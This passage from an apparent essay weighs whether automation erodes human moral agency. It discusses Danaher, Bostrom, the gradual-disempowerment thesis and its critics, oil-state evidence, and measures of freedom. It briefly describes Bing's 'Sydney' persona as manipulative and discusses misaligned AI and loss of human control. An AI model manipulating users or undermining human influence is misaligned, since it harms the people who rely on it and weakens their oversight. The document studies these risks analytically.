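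People could also try to keep up with machines by merging with them. *Automation and Utopia* calls this the Cyborg Utopia, which ranges from brain implants to a very close dependence on external devices. Enhanced people could continue to make discoveries and help others, so it would preserve the outlets that matter most morally. Danaher finds it less attractive than it looks. Enhanced people would be worth employing again, which could bring back the labour market he wants to escape, with competition for implants on top of competition for degrees. If only the rich could afford the best implants, the useful roles would again go to a few.

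### Games, and activities that survive being automated

The remaining option, which Danaher prefers, is the Virtual Utopia, in which people stop competing with machines. They leave production, discovery and the relief of suffering to machines, and devote themselves to activities whose point does not depend on outperforming them.

By "virtual", Danaher means a life that people have insulated from necessity, in which they know that they made up the rules and could choose others. Knitting circles and football leagues would qualify, so headsets are not required. He also thinks that much of what happens in computer-generated worlds is quite real, since people make friends there and can hurt one another. Carroll objects that rules are not arbitrary just because people invent them, since some changes would make basketball a worse game, and Danaher accepts the correction.

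He takes his idea of a game from Bernard Suits's 1978 dialogue *The Grasshopper*. For Suits, to play a game is to overcome unnecessary obstacles voluntarily. A game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a small ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the most efficient means, so a golfer may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. The players accept those rules because the rules make the activity possible.

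Suits imagines a future in which machines grant every wish. As Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) retells it, someone who wants a house only has to think about it, and mind-reading machines will build one. Nobody has to do anything in order to get something else, so the only activity left is playing games. Suits regards a life spent this way as the ideal of human existence.

Chess is the clearest real example of an activity that people kept doing after machines surpassed them. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and a program on an ordinary phone can now defeat any human player. If people had played chess to produce good moves, they would have stopped. Instead, Chess.com announced in December 2022 that it had passed 100 million members. That figure includes people who signed up once and never came back, and the pandemic and a popular television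 series brought in many newcomers, so it is not evidence that computers made chess more popular. It is enough to show that a game can thrive for decades after machines have become much better at it.

Chess players want to win under the rules by their own thinking, and a machine cannot do that for them. A cancer patient wants an accurate diagnosis and does not care how hard the doctor had to think. Once software makes better diagnoses, a doctor who insists on working unaided is serving herself rather than the patient. An activity that machines do better therefore remains worthwhile only to the extent that people value doing it for its own sake.

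Danaher offers three arguments that a life built around such activities would be a good one. Games let people develop a craftsman's dedication without the need to sell things, which would otherwise push them towards mediocre mass production. Games also leave room for what the philosopher Hannah Arendt called action, meaning spontaneous and creative activity among other people. Finally, idleness can make people freer, since they no longer have to please employers or customers. The arguments about craft and idleness mainly concern flourishing and self-government. Only the argument about action extends to public life. He says that people without jobs would have more time for politics, like the leisured classes of Greece and Rome. In his paper on moral patiency, he had doubted this hope because algorithms were taking over government.

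A review of the book, Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, quotes him as saying that the Virtual Utopia can "allow for the highest expressions of human agency, virtue, and talent". Unlike a career directing machines, it is open to everyone. He concedes that only one person can be world champion at a game, but millions can enjoy being decent players.

### Is enough at stake in a game?

Danaher adds to Suits's definition the condition that a game must be trivial and its players must know it. Winning does not make the world better, add to human knowledge or improve anyone's finances, except by accident. He needs the condition to keep jobs and religions from counting as games, since the people involved consider them very important. But the condition is also a serious problem for anyone who hopes that games will compensate for lost moral agency. The district nurse acts as a moral agent because a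 sick man depends on her, and nobody depends in that way on whether a player finds the best move.

Danaher argues that the pain, joy and friendship inside a game can be entirely real. He also draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's view that virtues make sense only within particular activities, so that people are courageous as soldiers or as footballers rather than in the abstract. If that is right, people can show courage as well in a game as on a battlefield, provided they pursue the game seriously.

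Games do involve moral choices, and so some moral agency. Anyone who plays chess online could consult a program in another window, and usually only her honesty stops her. The captain of an amateur football team may have to choose between winning a match and giving a nervous substitute his first game. These are decisions about how to treat other people, and players have to answer for them. A team can also be the best part of a lonely man's week.

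The moral part, however, comes from dealing with other people, and very little from the goal of the game. The captain would face similar choices if he ran a choir or shared a kitchen. Danaher even counts the triviality of games in their favour, because it keeps them from serving any wicked purpose and so makes them morally neutral in their wider consequences. But if games can do so little harm outside themselves, they can't do much good there either. His own example of agency at its highest was the philosophy student who gives as effectively as she can, and nothing she could do in a game would be equivalent.

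He considers the complaint that people who withdraw from work would become selfish. He begins the chapter with the *hikikomori*, the roughly half a million young Japanese who shut themselves away at home, but denies that he is recommending their way of life. He replies first that people who didn't have to work could spend more time with their families and friends. His second reply is that withdrawal looks selfish only while others have to support those who withdraw, and in a world of automated abundance nobody would be living off anyone else's labour. The first reply is good. The second defends the players from blame, but they would not be letting anyone down only because nobody would need them, and that makes the loss of moral agency worse.

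People may have no right to refuse automation, according to another argument in the chapter. If self-driving cars are safer, Danaher thinks it is clearly wrong to put others at risk by insisting on driving. The same reasoning could apply wherever machines relieve suffering better than people do. Someone who cares about famine victims should then let machines run the relief operation, so her conscience would lead her to give up work in which she used to exercise it. Like a driver who gives up her car to protect cyclists, she would make one moral decision in place of many. The chance to exercise agency in another activity, such as chess, would not comfort her much.

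Games compensate well for lost skill, challenge and company, but rather poorly for lost responsibility. The remaining case for compensation depends on friendship, family and care, where people still matter to one another.

### Could machines make leisure and parenting pointless as well?

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on catastrophic risks, asks in *Deep Utopia* (2024) what people would do if technology went extremely well. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that most earlier utopias were shallow. They distributed goods fairly and gave everyone free health care, but scarcity and sickness remained. Bostrom imagines a civilisation that has solved such problems altogether.

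He distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In the shallow version, machines do every job and people fill their time with leisure. In the deep version, much of leisure loses its point too, because it also involves effort for a result. People go to the gym to get fit, but a drug could make them fit. They study to understand a subject, but advanced technology might give them the understanding directly. Parents try to comfort, teach and protect their children, but a machine might do all of this more patiently and with fewer mistakes.

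For exercise and learning, much of Suits's answer still works. A runner can treat the marathon as a game and refuse the drug, just as a golfer refuses to carry the ball to the hole. Bostrom himself points to things that could keep life from being empty: pleasure, rich experience, activities people do for their own sake, and purposes they set themselves or receive from one another.

Parenting is a harder case because the child hasn't chosen to take part in her parents' challenge. If a machine would calm a crying baby in one minute and her father takes ten, he can't justify the extra nine minutes of crying by saying that he enjoys the challenge. Combined with Danaher's argument about driving, Bostrom's example seems to imply that a conscientious father should hand the baby over to the machine.

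That conclusion follows only if the father and the machine would give the child the same thing. An older child who has had a bad day at school may want her father in particular to listen, because he was there when she was small and could have been doing something else. A machine that listens better doesn't satisfy that wish, just as it doesn't satisfy a bereaved friend who wants a letter from the person she knows. When people want something from one particular person, nobody else can substitute, however skilled, and that person remains responsible for giving or refusing it. This protects only part of parenting, since it gives no reason for a father to choose his daughter's antibiotics himself, and a newborn may not mind who rocks her.

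The people closest to care work seem to take a similar view. According to Boston Review, Hester and Srnicek find that paid carers often name parts of their jobs that machines could usefully take over, leaving more time for the parts that need a human connection. In surveys they cite, pensioners are significantly more open to robots in elder care than other groups. An old man may prefer to be washed by a machine and visited by his son. Automation would then remove a duty that embarrassed them both and leave the one that depends on their relationship.

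Bostrom's argument also assumes technology far beyond anything available, so it can't show that people who lose their jobs in the next few decades will have nothing worthwhile to do. It does show that moral agency is more secure in personal relationships than in achievement or usefulness, because people can still want one another's attention even when they need nothing else.

This argument assumes that people have enough to live on. Danaher says he sets that issue aside, and he calls his book a long thought experiment. But his objections to the Cyborg Utopia include a worry, borrowed from the journalist Mark O'Connell, that people who replace their biology with technology will depend on whoever controls it, more likely corporations than individuals. The Virtual Utopia has the same weakness, because machines would supply its players with food, housing and many of their games. Friends can play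 chess without anyone's permission, but they still have to eat, and if nobody needs their labour they can't bargain by threatening to withhold it.

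## The case that losses spread from one institution to another

Dockers who close a port by striking can win a pay rise, and a government that wants the port open may even change a law for them. Once the cranes and lorries are automated, ships will sail even if the dockers strike. The dockers then lose influence over their employer and, with it, some of their influence over the government.

Kulveit and colleagues generalise from connections like this one. They argue that a loss in one institution weakens people's means of recovery in the others, which makes it harder to use politics to make up for losses in the economy, or culture to make up for losses in politics. Their argument is theoretical and consists of mechanisms and historical illustrations, with no new data.

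### Influence that comes from being useful

Kulveit and his co-authors call an institution "aligned", a word more often used of AI systems, to the extent that it gives people what they want. They think the economy, states and culture are fairly well aligned at present because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and boycotting companies, and because they can't run without human labour and thought. Whoever is in charge therefore has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative.

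In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Firms sell coffee because people want it and have money, and people have money mainly because other firms need their work. If AI did that work, firms would by default stop paying people for it, and would have less reason to make what workers want.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who wants a skilled workforce and a willing army has a reason to build schools and extend rights, even if he cares about neither. Dictators need police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

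Culture used to depend entirely on people to spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. Machines that write and pass on ideas, partly to other machines, could keep such an ideology going.

People can have this kind of influence without exercising moral agency. A man who never votes, and who pays tax only because his employer deducts it, still gives the government a reason to keep him healthy. If he loses that influence, he can't regain it by becoming more public-spirited, because it came from the tax he paid.

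He would still have his vote, but Kulveit and his co-authors expect votes to count for less. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Machines would not refuse an order to break up a protest, and a government that didn't need people's cooperation would risk less by ignoring them. They acknowledge that nobody has ever seen a society that doesn't need its people. This makes it hard to tell how much of a government's good behaviour comes from needing its people and how much from elections, courts or ordinary decency.

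### Why other institutions might not correct the loss

People usually expect institutions to check one another. States regulate markets, for example, and public opinion restrains states. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that these checks would be enough.

The links between institutions can work for or against human values. Companies can use their money to influence laws and attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades to protect its sales. AI companies could likewise spend part of their profits on lobbying against limits on automation. If this increased their profits, they could then spend more on lobbying.

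But neutral links between institutions can also spread corrections. The tobacco industry eventually lost much of the argument as doctors published the evidence and legislatures banned smoking in many public places, and far fewer Americans smoke now than in the 1960s. In the discussion that followed his critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025), the researcher Tom Davidson asks why the three systems wouldn't keep one another in reasonable order if they start that way. Neutral links make it possible for a loss to spread, but to show that this is likely, one would also have to show that something pushes all the institutions in the same direction.

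The second reason explains this push, because similar incentives act on all of them. Firms adopt AI to cut costs, and they resist regulation to protect future profits. States race to develop it for economic and military advantage, and some people who have romances with chatbots try to reduce the stigma. None of them has to want humans to have less influence. If similar incentives lead a state to replace its own staff, workers whom firms have replaced are less able to rely on it for help.

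This is the most convincing of the three claims, but the incentives to automate are stronger for some institutions than for others. A firm that keeps expensive staff can go bankrupt within a year, while a country that keeps human judges does not lose its citizens to a neighbour with cheaper courts. States do compete in war and trade, so the argument fits armies and tax bases better than it fits courts or schools.

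### What happens when the state pays everyone

The remaining claim is that using one institution to correct another shifts the burden instead of removing it. The main example is redistribution. A nurse who earns $40,000 a year might pay $10,000 of it in tax. If she emigrates, the treasury loses $10,000 a year and a hospital loses a nurse. If machines take over nursing, the government could tax AI companies and pay her $30,000 a year, so she has as much to spend as before. But the treasury would then save $30,000 a year if she emigrated. She would depend on payments from a government that no longer needs her taxes or her work.

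Redistribution has restored her purchasing power, but it has also made her safety depend on the state just when the state has lost a reason of its own to look after her. Officials can also suspend her income, which gives them a power over her that they lacked when she earned a wage.

Her vote still counts for something. Pensioners in rich democracies already live largely on public money, yet governments are nervous about cutting pensions, so people can evidently depend on the state without losing power over it. But a government that cuts pensions also angers workers, whom it needs, because they have retired parents and expect to draw pensions themselves. No democracy has tried making nearly everyone as dependent on the state as pensioners are.

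Davidson suggests that the state could avoid this dependence by using taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, requiring them to invest it, and letting them spend only the interest. At a return of 4%, the nurse would need a fund of $750,000 to draw $30,000 a year. Her income would then not depend on a new government decision every year.

In a comment titled *Also very rough response*, Kulveit objects to relying on investments, arguing that property rights exist only because states enforce them, so the state would become a more "load-bearing" part of the system. Davidson asked why the system would depend on the state more than it does today. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that someone who loses her savings can still live on her wages, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. That is a good answer, but Davidson's fund would still improve on annual payments, because a government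 would find it harder to confiscate everyone's property unnoticed than to let a benefit fall behind prices.

Burdens can shift between other institutions as well. If the state regulates AI-generated culture to protect people from manipulation, officials gain power over what citizens hear. If citizens then take more direct control of the state, whoever shapes public opinion gains more control over the state. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that people play a shell game with the problem. When he brings up the economy, they point to the state, when he brings up the state, they point to culture, and when he brings up culture, they point back to economics or government. He grants that each answer is reasonable on its own, but objects that each relies on another institution that is losing its need for people at the same time.

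### States that live on oil

Oil exporters are the closest thing to a historical test. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on income from abroad, such as oil revenue, that few of its citizens help to produce. Such a government doesn't need most people's work to fund itself, and Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to illustrate how governments become more independent of their citizens.

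Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, pooled data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He measured each country's reliance on oil by its fuel exports as a share of GDP, and tested whether greater reliance was still associated with less democracy after accounting for other explanations, such as the influence of Islam. Accounting for Islam mattered because ten of the fifteen states most reliant on oil were in the Middle East or North Africa. *The Paradox of Plenty and Democracy* (Developing World Politics, 2012) summarises his results as showing that oil hindered democracy outside the Middle East too, even where exports were fairly small, and that other minerals had a similar effect.

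Ross tested several explanations and found at least tentative support for them. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low, so the public has less cause to demand representation. They can also buy support through patronage or spend more on internal security. Growth from oil may also fail to bring the social changes that tend to produce democracy.

The tax explanation matters most to the case of the nurse, and specialists dispute it. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand that governments account for how they used the money. According to Waterbury, harsh taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy.

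Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the whole finding. Comparisons between countries can mislead, because weak institutions might both keep a country authoritarian and stop it from developing industries other than oil. Oil would then appear to have caused the dictatorship. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed the same countries over long periods, with data going back to 1800 for some measures, and tested whether each became less democratic as its reliance on resources grew. This method removes the influence of any national characteristic that stays constant. They found no association between growing reliance and authoritarianism, and many versions of their analysis suggested that resources helped democracy.

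In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per head before 1918, so we can learn very little about oil from the first century of data. Until the 1970s, a handful of international companies also kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies.

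From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries producing at least $100 of oil per head. When Andersen and Ross raised the threshold to $500, the other countries' rate was five times as high. They also found the post-1980 effect using Haber and Menaldo's own method of following countries over time.

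Missing data explain part of the remaining disagreement. Authoritarian governments publish fewer statistics, and researchers usually discard incomplete entries, which leaves too many democracies in their samples. In a later study, *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, Lall instead estimated each missing value several times from the rest of the data. With these estimates included, several studies that had conflicted all showed that oil wealth has hindered democracy, but only since the nationalisations of the 1970s. The same correction undermined Ross's original result, which leaves a narrower but better supported claim than the one he first made.

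The timing supports the idea that governments respond less to people they don't need. Oil had little effect on politics while foreign companies took most of the profits, and the effect appeared once governments had the money. Most of this evidence concerns dictatorships that stay dictatorships, whereas the worry about AI extends to existing democracies. Lall's reanalysis is more disturbing on that point because it suggests that oil revenue has also destabilised democracies since 1980.

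Norway and Botswana are important exceptions. In the mid-1990s Norway's fuel exports were worth 13% of its GDP, and Botswana's exports of other minerals were worth 35%, yet both were democracies. Being a settled democracy before it found oil may have protected Norway. In Latin America, oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*. Oil money evidently makes it easier for a government to ignore its citizens, but not every government that has it does so.

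AI differs from oil in ways that could make the effect stronger or weaker. Oil states still need human soldiers, police and clerks, and AI might replace many of them, so the oil evidence may understate the danger. But AI profits would go first to companies, as oil profits once did. A government funded mainly by taxes on a few AI companies would depend on them, which might limit its power without giving ordinary citizens any more power.

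### Attempts to explain the spiral

Two 2026 papers by the AI researcher Subramanyam Sahoo describe how losses might start to spread and why they might not stop. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* describes how AI systems that promote whatever attracts most attention lead governments to focus on visible crises and neglect slow, serious problems. Emergencies use up the money and experts needed for prevention, so officials delegate more decisions to machines and eventually can no longer tell when a machine is wrong. By then the machines may be optimising for values that people have since abandoned.

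Sahoo expresses part of this as an equation. Let *C* be officials' capacity to challenge a machine's recommendations, and *D* the share of decisions made without human deliberation. With Sahoo's chosen rates, the equation is:

*C* next year = *C* this year × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09*U*)

Here *U* is 1 if the capacity goes unused and 0 if officials use it. If officials delegate everything, their capacity shrinks by 17% a year, and about 6% remains after 15 years. Sahoo reports that capacity passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 8 to 50 years at other rates. He concludes that such a point exists whatever the exact rates.

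But in the equation, capacity can never grow. Hiring, training and practice can at best keep it level. The model therefore can't show that the loss is irreversible, because irreversibility is one of its assumptions.

The historical evidence is weak too. Sahoo calculates that American federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. That fits the claim that emergencies crowd out prevention, but it doesn't test whether delegation to AI destroys officials' judgement, since people set those budgets. The figures are also hard to accept, because Sahoo puts prevention at about 86% of all federal spending before the crisis. The government spent roughly $2.7 trillion in 2007, and $150 billion is less than 6% of that.

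Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that the spiral starts in culture. People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering, but culture shapes what they want, so they may experience a harmful cultural change as just a change in their own tastes. Their new values then affect politics, which affects regulation, and looser regulation lets AI spread further.

Sahoo illustrates this with Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and those posts became training data for later models. Researchers then found that models from other companies could easily take on the same persona. In this case, machines and people spread a cultural pattern that nobody designed.

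The Sydney case is a poor example of a change that people fail to notice, because journalists were soon writing about it, and Kulveit and his co-authors report that companies now usually adjust their models to prevent such behaviour. Sahoo's definition of memetic capture also requires that people no longer recognise it. People who complain are therefore not fully captured, but those who stay silent may be either captured or content. Telling these apart would require a measure of human influence that doesn't rely on people's own opinions, which Sahoo has so far only proposed.

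### Would anyone stay in control?

Davidson agrees that people may stop earning wages, but he doesn't think this would disempower everyone, because people would still own capital. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, and if they did earn wages, governments could tax those wages. People with most of the money could also decide which cultural products succeeded. He finds it hard to see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control, especially if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them.

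He concludes that the convincing versions of the thesis either involve misaligned AI, which doesn't do what people want, or leave a few people with extreme power. There are coherent scenarios in which everyone loses power even though researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment, but he guesses that these are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

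Kulveit replies that people at the top of large institutions are often closer to servants than masters. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has very little say in how the government uses it. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that British kings lost their powers through open conflict, in which Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The example therefore supports the claim that someone can keep formal authority without real power, but it is weak evidence that this happens gradually and without a fight.

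Kulveit and Davidson also disagree about consumers. Kulveit argues that culture largely determines what people want, so whoever produces most of it can influence demand without much money. Davidson answers that humans will own the AI systems that produce culture. A co-author of Kulveit's responds that people already produce clickbait for profit, and that competing companies would use AI to do the same. Human ownership would help only if the owners or their customers wanted something better than clickbait.

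Another author objected that Davidson had examined the economy in isolation and so missed how losses in different institutions reinforce each other. This author worried most that people would come to believe in handing power to AI as quickly as possible. Davidson agreed that ordinary competition could spread this belief even if people stayed rich. He sees it mainly as pressure to rely on misaligned AI.

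Much of this dispute concerns whether humanity as a whole could lose control. That question matters less to the dockers, because a docker who has lost his say in how the country is run does not regain it when a few hundred other people keep theirs. Davidson himself finds the process much more convincing as an account of how most people lose influence while those who own capital and control AI keep theirs.

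A more hopeful reply is that AI could extend ordinary people's abilities. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commenter imagines an AI that remains open to correction and works as part of its user, more like prosthetic legs than a sedan chair. Dockers who could no longer close the port would then have an excellent negotiator. Kulveit doubts that AI will reach people in this form. In *Shell Games and Flinches*, he argues that powerful companies and governments will build the most capable systems after weaker AI has already changed those institutions, so the systems are unlikely to represent individuals faithfully.

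Davidson also argues that a gradual process gives people time to see what is going wrong and respond. This is an advantage over a sudden takeover, but people can use that time only while they still have some influence. For example, a strike against automated cranes works best before the cranes are installed, when the port still depends on the strikers' labour.

### Active lives without influence

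Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone becoming passive, unlike the crisis Danaher fears. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture with the present position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped them make more elaborate traditional art, share knowledge more widely and build stronger ties between tribes. In some ways their cultures are more vibrant than ever, yet they have relatively little influence within the states around them.

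Kulveit and his co-authors call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich and creative but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

The objection that people can act elsewhere therefore answers Danaher better than it answers the thesis of gradual disempowerment. If the nurse who now lives on state payments ran a choir, that alone would give the government no new reason to listen to her. The choir could give it one if its members organised, since political movements have often begun in private associations, but they would need some way to put pressure on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

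Private life also depends on influence more than Danaher's account suggests. If the government cut the nurse's payments and she could do nothing about it, she might have to give up the choir and spend her days looking for food. She would still make hard moral choices, such as whether her father should eat before she did, but she would have far less freedom to decide what to do with her life.

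## Whether agency in one area can be exchanged for agency in another

If a nurse loses her job to machines and then starts a choir, she has lost agency in one domain and gained it in another. People who say that the gain offsets the loss could mean that the choir gives her as much agency as nursing did, which would compensate her in kind. Or they could mean that some other good makes the loss worth accepting. For example, the machines might make fewer mistakes than she did, so that fewer patients die. In that case she has not regained any agency, and society has accepted that loss in return for less harm.

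### Giving up agency to reduce harm

Berber (2023), in *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil*, asks whether that exchange is a good one. Suppose automated systems came to do much less harm than people when making high-stakes decisions, such as medical ones. People could let the systems decide, or they could keep deciding for themselves and accept that more people would get hurt.

Berber compares this to a choice that some theologians attribute to God. On the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's account, God allows evil because preventing it would deny people free will, which is worth more than the harm it leads to. Anyone who accepts this might conclude that people should also keep their moral agency, despite the harm they do with it.

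The comparison is limited because God's choice covers the whole of human life, whereas a hospital that automates diagnosis leaves its doctors free to act as moral agents everywhere else. Also, the doctors lose agency while the patients benefit.

Berber suggests considering each domain, or even each use of a system, separately. Automation that saves hundreds of lives might be worth the loss of agency, while automation that only raises profits might not. People already give up agency in some areas, as when victims of theft leave the thief's punishment to the courts, and most people think this is better than letting victims take revenge.

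Decisions to automate separate domains could together leave people with very little agency anywhere, even if each decision was reasonable. Whoever automates one domain can say that people still have agency in the others, much as in Kulveit's shell game, so somebody would have to keep track of how much agency people have left overall.

Sometimes people can reduce harm without giving up agency. In the American child-protection trial, the social workers kept the final say and hospital admissions for injuries still fell. Berber finds a similar arrangement, in which a machine recommends and explains while a person decides, the most attractive in theory. In practice, human review takes time, and in medicine the delay can be fatal. A doctor also has a reason to defer to a more accurate system even when she disagrees with it, because she can expect more blame if she overrules it and is wrong than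 if she goes along with it.

Even when a reduction in harm justifies the loss, the doctor has less to decide than she used to. To have as much agency as before, she must find it elsewhere.

### Counting agency

We can say that she has found as much agency only if amounts of agency can be compared. William Lucy, a legal philosopher at Durham, argues in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency* that this is possible in principle. He starts with two ways to stop speeding. A legislature can set a limit and punish drivers who break it, which leaves each driver to decide whether to comply. Or manufacturers can build cars that cannot exceed the limit.

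He then imagines a country that replaces most of its private law with technology of this kind. Contracts execute automatically, electronic fences enforce property boundaries, and infallible cars and robot surgeons leave no careless driving or botched operations to sue over. He thinks that country would have less human agency than existing ones if everything else stayed the same.

Lucy considers the reply that automation would free people to exercise agency in more fulfilling ways. He admits that this would prove him wrong if anyone could guarantee it. He doubts that it will happen, because the companies behind the technology have shown little respect for their users' agency or privacy. This isn't a strong reason, since a company that disregards its users' privacy may still give them more free time, and how they spend that time is largely up to them.

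Both sides here assume that agency comes in amounts. To defend that assumption, Lucy borrows a method for measuring freedom from the political philosophers Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter. Steiner's formula is:

overall freedom = *F* / (*F* + *U*)

*F* is the number of actions a person is free to perform, and *U* is the number other people prevent her from performing. Lucy adapts an example of Carter's with three actions: walking down a street, taking a glass of orange juice from someone's premises, and walking away. If an electronic fence stops you but not me from taking the juice, I score 3/3 and you score 2/3. I also have one more opportunity for agency than you.

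The method needs rules for what counts as one action. A marksman who tenses his finger also pulls a trigger, kills a hostage-taker and saves four lives. Carter counts this as a single action because the marksman did everything else by tensing his finger and could have foreseen the results. Carter also counts types of action, so buying *Winnie the Pooh* and buying Kant are both instances of buying a book. He counts only actions that could all take place together.

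Nobody could apply this method to a whole life, and Carter himself suggests using substitutes, such as an existing index of human freedom. Lucy notes that, ironically, agency would be easiest to count in a society that monitored everyone's movements. A more serious problem is that the method counts the actions open to people, whereas Danaher worries about how often they act as responsible agents. A nurse who has been made redundant but receives a generous basic income has more options on a Monday morning than she had when she was due on the ward at seven, even if she stays in bed.

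The count also leaves out refraining, which Carter excludes because it has no definite place and time. Lucy accepts that people also exercise agency by refraining, so the count misses some agency, and this omission is serious for moral agency. When a driver who is late for work keeps to the speed limit outside a school, the morally important thing is that she doesn't speed. If her next car can't speed, the count includes the lost option of speeding but not the lost chance to decide against it.

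In an interview, *Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter, 2021), Carter rejects Steiner's view that the total freedom in a group is constant, so that whatever one person loses, another gains. Carter thinks the total depends on property rights, scarcity and how willing people are to cooperate. Even if the total amount of agency were constant, so that someone always gained what another person lost, this would do little to help the nurse if her share went to a hospital manager.

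Someone who loses agency would find even less comfort in its going to a machine. Lucy takes this possibility seriously because his definition of agency is minimal enough to include some AI systems, which register their surroundings and act on them. So automation might leave the world with as much agency as before. He answers that machines are tools, valuable only for what they do for others, while people also matter in themselves. A transfer of agency from people to machines is therefore a loss even if the total stays the same.

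### Which options people lose

Carter wants to count options without judging them because he thinks freedom is valuable as such. A woman may be glad that she could emigrate, even if she never intends to and could not name anything she would do abroad. If freedom were valuable only for the particular things it let people do, a list of useful freedoms would be enough, and there would be no reason to ask how much freedom anyone had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, Ronald Dworkin and the later John Rawls took roughly that view. They understood calls for more liberty as calls for particular liberties, chosen because they serve other values.

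The philosopher Charles Taylor gave the best-known argument against measuring freedom by counting restrictions in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1985, first published in 1979). He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but had very few traffic lights. Most people in Britain worshipped at most once a week, and many had to stop at red lights several times a day. If freedom depended only on how many acts a government obstructs, Albania might be the freer country. Taylor thought this absurd. People care more about religious freedom because religion is central to how they live, while a red light only delays them.

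Defenders of counting can answer that Taylor counted badly. A ban on religion stops people from praying at home, teaching their children a creed, printing scripture and meeting in one another's houses, as well as going to church on Sunday, while a red light stops them from crossing one junction for a minute. A proper count might therefore show that Britain has more freedom.

That answer deals with Albania but not with the general point. Suppose one rule bars a man from his dying mother's hospital room for an hour, and another bars him from an empty car park for an hour. The car park is larger and offers more room to move about, so the second rule might even be worse on a purely physical count, but no recount would persuade the man that it was.

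Matthew Kramer, another philosopher of freedom, proposes a compromise that begins with the physical extent of people's options and then gives extra weight to the more valuable ones. Carter objects that this mixes up how much freedom people have with how much good it does them, though he agrees that both matter. So even on Carter's view, someone could have as much freedom overall as before and still have lost the freedoms she most needed. Measuring two freedoms on the same scale doesn't show that one can replace the other.

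The case for weighting decisions rather than just counting them is even stronger for moral agency. A chess player makes dozens of decisions in an evening, while a daughter may make only one: that her father can no longer live alone. Hardly anyone would say the chess player has exercised dozens of times as much moral agency.

Taylor's objection still allows for exchange, but it changes how much of one activity is needed to make up for the loss of another. The call-centre worker who reads from a script makes hundreds of small choices a day, but very few of them matter. If she loses the job and spends one afternoon a week with a lonely neighbour, she may gain more moral agency than she lost. The nurse who noticed that a patient had stopped eating would need much more than an afternoon a week to make up for the loss of that work.

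### Losses that gains elsewhere can't repair

Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, rejects exchange for the things that matter most. She judges a society by what each person in it is able to do and to be, which she calls their capabilities, and lists ten that every government should secure. They include health, play, attachment to other people, planning one's own life, and control over one's political and material surroundings. A government can't make up for a lack of one by providing a lot of another, or by handing out money. Nussbaum says in Civil Service College Singapore's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* that the capabilities "are not commensurable with one another". A citizen who may not practise her religion has a valid complaint even if she is comfortable, well fed and otherwise secure.

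Nussbaum's position is less strict than it sounds, because she asks only for an ample minimum of each capability. Nothing else can make up for falling below a minimum, but her theory leaves most questions open once people are above it. A country could automate a great deal without wronging anyone in her sense, provided that everybody stayed above all ten minimums.

Nussbaum's list protects politics more clearly than work. It includes being able to take part effectively in the political choices that govern one's life. On work, it includes the right to seek employment on equal terms with others and to be treated as a thinking person at work. If machines did everything, people would still have an equal right to seek employment, but there would be no jobs. Perhaps Nussbaum would call that an empty right. Even so, her list gives much more support to the view that nothing can replace a vote than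 to the same view about a job.

Two of Nussbaum's ten capabilities, planning one's life and attachment to others, are part of all the others. If people are well nourished but have no say over their own health and diet, she writes, others are looking after them as they would look after infants. This closely resembles Danaher's picture of moral patients. It also suggests that people who kept their jobs, votes and families could still lose something important if they no longer planned anything in those areas of life.

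Nussbaum and Danaher disagree about people who choose not to act. For Nussbaum, someone who fasts has a capability that someone who is starving lacks, because she could eat. Likewise, a man who could join a campaign but prefers to garden has lost nothing on her account, whereas Danaher would say that he is exercising less agency. If automation mainly makes people less inclined to act, Danaher therefore has a reason to worry that Nussbaum may not share.

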